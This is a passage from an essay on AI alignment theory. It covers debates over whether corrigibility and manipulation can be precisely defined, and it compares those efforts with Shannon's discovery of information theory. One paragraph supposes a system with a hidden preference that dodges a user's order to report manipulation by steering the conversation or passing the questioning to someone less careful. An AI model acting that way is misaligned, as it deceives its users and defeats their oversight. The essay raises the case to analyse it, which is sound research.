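The argument from free will doesn't establish this by itself. In everyday speech, "information" also mixed meaning, truth and novelty, and Shannon still found a precise quantity that kept only part of that mix. Byrnes allows for this possibility, citing intuitive physics, which is wrong in places but roughly matches real physics. His case therefore rests mainly on the failures in the table, and someone may yet propose a rule that isn't in it.

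Max Harms, one of the researchers behind the proposal to make corrigibility a system's only goal, defended a version of the first rule that protects people's basic values but not their plans. Under this version, the system could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it couldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs to make you care more about them. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated his objection, though he still didn't know how to build this distinction into the kind of system he studies. The rule would also forbid a conversation about pigs that the listener would later be glad of, and Harms calls it a stopgap.

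Wentworth argued that a True Name for corrigibility exists. A general problem-solver breaks problems into smaller ones and hands them to parts of itself. For example, the part that has to dry a sweater in time for a party could do its job better by taking over the part that is planning the rest of the evening. A mind whose parts regularly did this couldn't solve complicated problems, so any mind that works must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guessed that there is one natural way to do this, and admitted that his argument doesn't identify it.

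Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party at the back of their mind, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. Wentworth answered that people do lose track of their purposes. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the parts of a mind serve a common goal, which an AI system and its users may not share. The parts could also avoid interfering with each other for a simpler reason. As another commenter suggested, a part that plans a trip may only be able to consider moves like "turn left at the light", not brainwashing. That limit would protect the mind without defining manipulation, and it wouldn't carry over to an AI system that has to talk to people about everything.

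Another reply is to judge an action by a vote among all of a person's possible future selves, including those from worlds where the system acted differently. If an advertisement would make everyone who sees it want a world full of paperclips, most future selves won't have seen it and will vote against showing it. But if the system can choose among many experiences that would make someone care more about cats or more about dogs, the vote depends on how much weight each experience gets, which the proposal doesn't specify. The baseline in Yudkowsky's optimisation power had the same problem.

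Several commenters thought people could manage without an exact definition, because clear cases exist and users could order a system to report anything they might regard as manipulation. In one exchange, participants tested this idea on a hypothetical system that secretly prefers a future full of pink ponies. If the system admits to presenting ponies favourably, the user can tell it to stop. But it might steer the conversation so that the user never asks, or give the job of asking to someone less careful, so the order works only if the system already wants to obey it in spirit.

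### Was anyone close to Shannon?

In 2024 Wentworth asked for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and put information theory first on his own tentative list. The closest work he knew of, notably Nyquist's, was twenty years older and lacked the core ideas, and nobody seemed to have come significantly closer in between. If that is right, a field can lack a central concept for decades until one unusual person finds it, and alignment researchers have more reason to look for such concepts themselves.

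The record supports him on the coding theorem for noisy channels, which none of Shannon's known rivals proved. The claim is too strong for the rest of the theory. Hartley already had a common unit for telegrams and pictures in the 1920s, and several of Shannon's contemporaries arrived at his formula for a noisy line, or at a similar formula.

Nobody can say how long others would have taken to find the theorem, because Shannon published it first. One commenter noted that we can test such estimates only when people ignore a discovery long enough for others to repeat it, as happened with Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Shannon's colleagues took up his theory within a few years, which suggests that they were ready for it. He had also inherited a problem that companies wanted solved, a logarithmic measure and a physical theory of noise.

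### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the conditions that helped Shannon with the situation of researchers who want to define agency or values.

| Condition | Communication in 1948 | Agency | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on a practical task | Yes | Partly | No |
| Rough measures are already in use | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Researchers can leave out a hard part | Yes | Partly | No |
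| A theorem settles the definition | Yes, from 1948 | No | No |
| There is time to repair mistakes | Yes | Uncertain | Doubtful |

Telephone companies agreed on what success meant, because anyone could compare the message received with the message sent. Developers broadly agree on what they want to know about agency, which is whether a system will keep pursuing a goal in unfamiliar situations, but they have no standard way to check an answer in advance. With values, people disagree about what counts as success. If a user changes their mind after a long talk with an AI system, some people may say the system helped the user, while others may say it manipulated them.

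Rough measures of values are better established than rough measures of agency. People use prices, votes and ratings every day and know many of the ways they fail, much as telegraph engineers knew the faults of counting words per minute. Researchers have tested measures of goal-directedness only on a small scale.

Shannon could leave out meaning because a line can deliver a telegram correctly whatever its meaning. Researchers studying agency can similarly set aside whether a system has feelings or conscious intentions and study only what it does. This helps, but they also need to predict what the system will do in untested situations, and for that they may have to look inside it. Cannell tried to leave out the content of people's values by having AI systems increase people's options, but such a system still has to determine which options matter, and to whom.

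The missing theorems are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Shannon's theorem was itself part of the discovery. A more useful test is whether there is a question for a theorem to answer. For agency, the question could be how many test games it takes to tell whether a chess program is planning or looking up memorised moves. People can ask this without any measure of agency, and a measure that gave the exact number would have the kind of support that entropy has. For values, a similar question would be how badly off a system could leave people, by their own standards, after learning from 1,000 of their judgements. But "by their own standards" already assumes the definition of values that the theorem is supposed to justify.

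Mathematicians took about ten years to fill the gaps in Shannon's proofs. Engineers used the theory in the meantime without much risk, because a bad code garbles messages and someone notices. Soares wrote in 2018 that haste was essential, because he saw very powerful AI systems as a likely cause of catastrophe and many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the pace of machine learning. Faults in a measure of agency might still appear early, if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Faults in a definition of values are harder to catch, because people the system had manipulated might report that they were satisfied.
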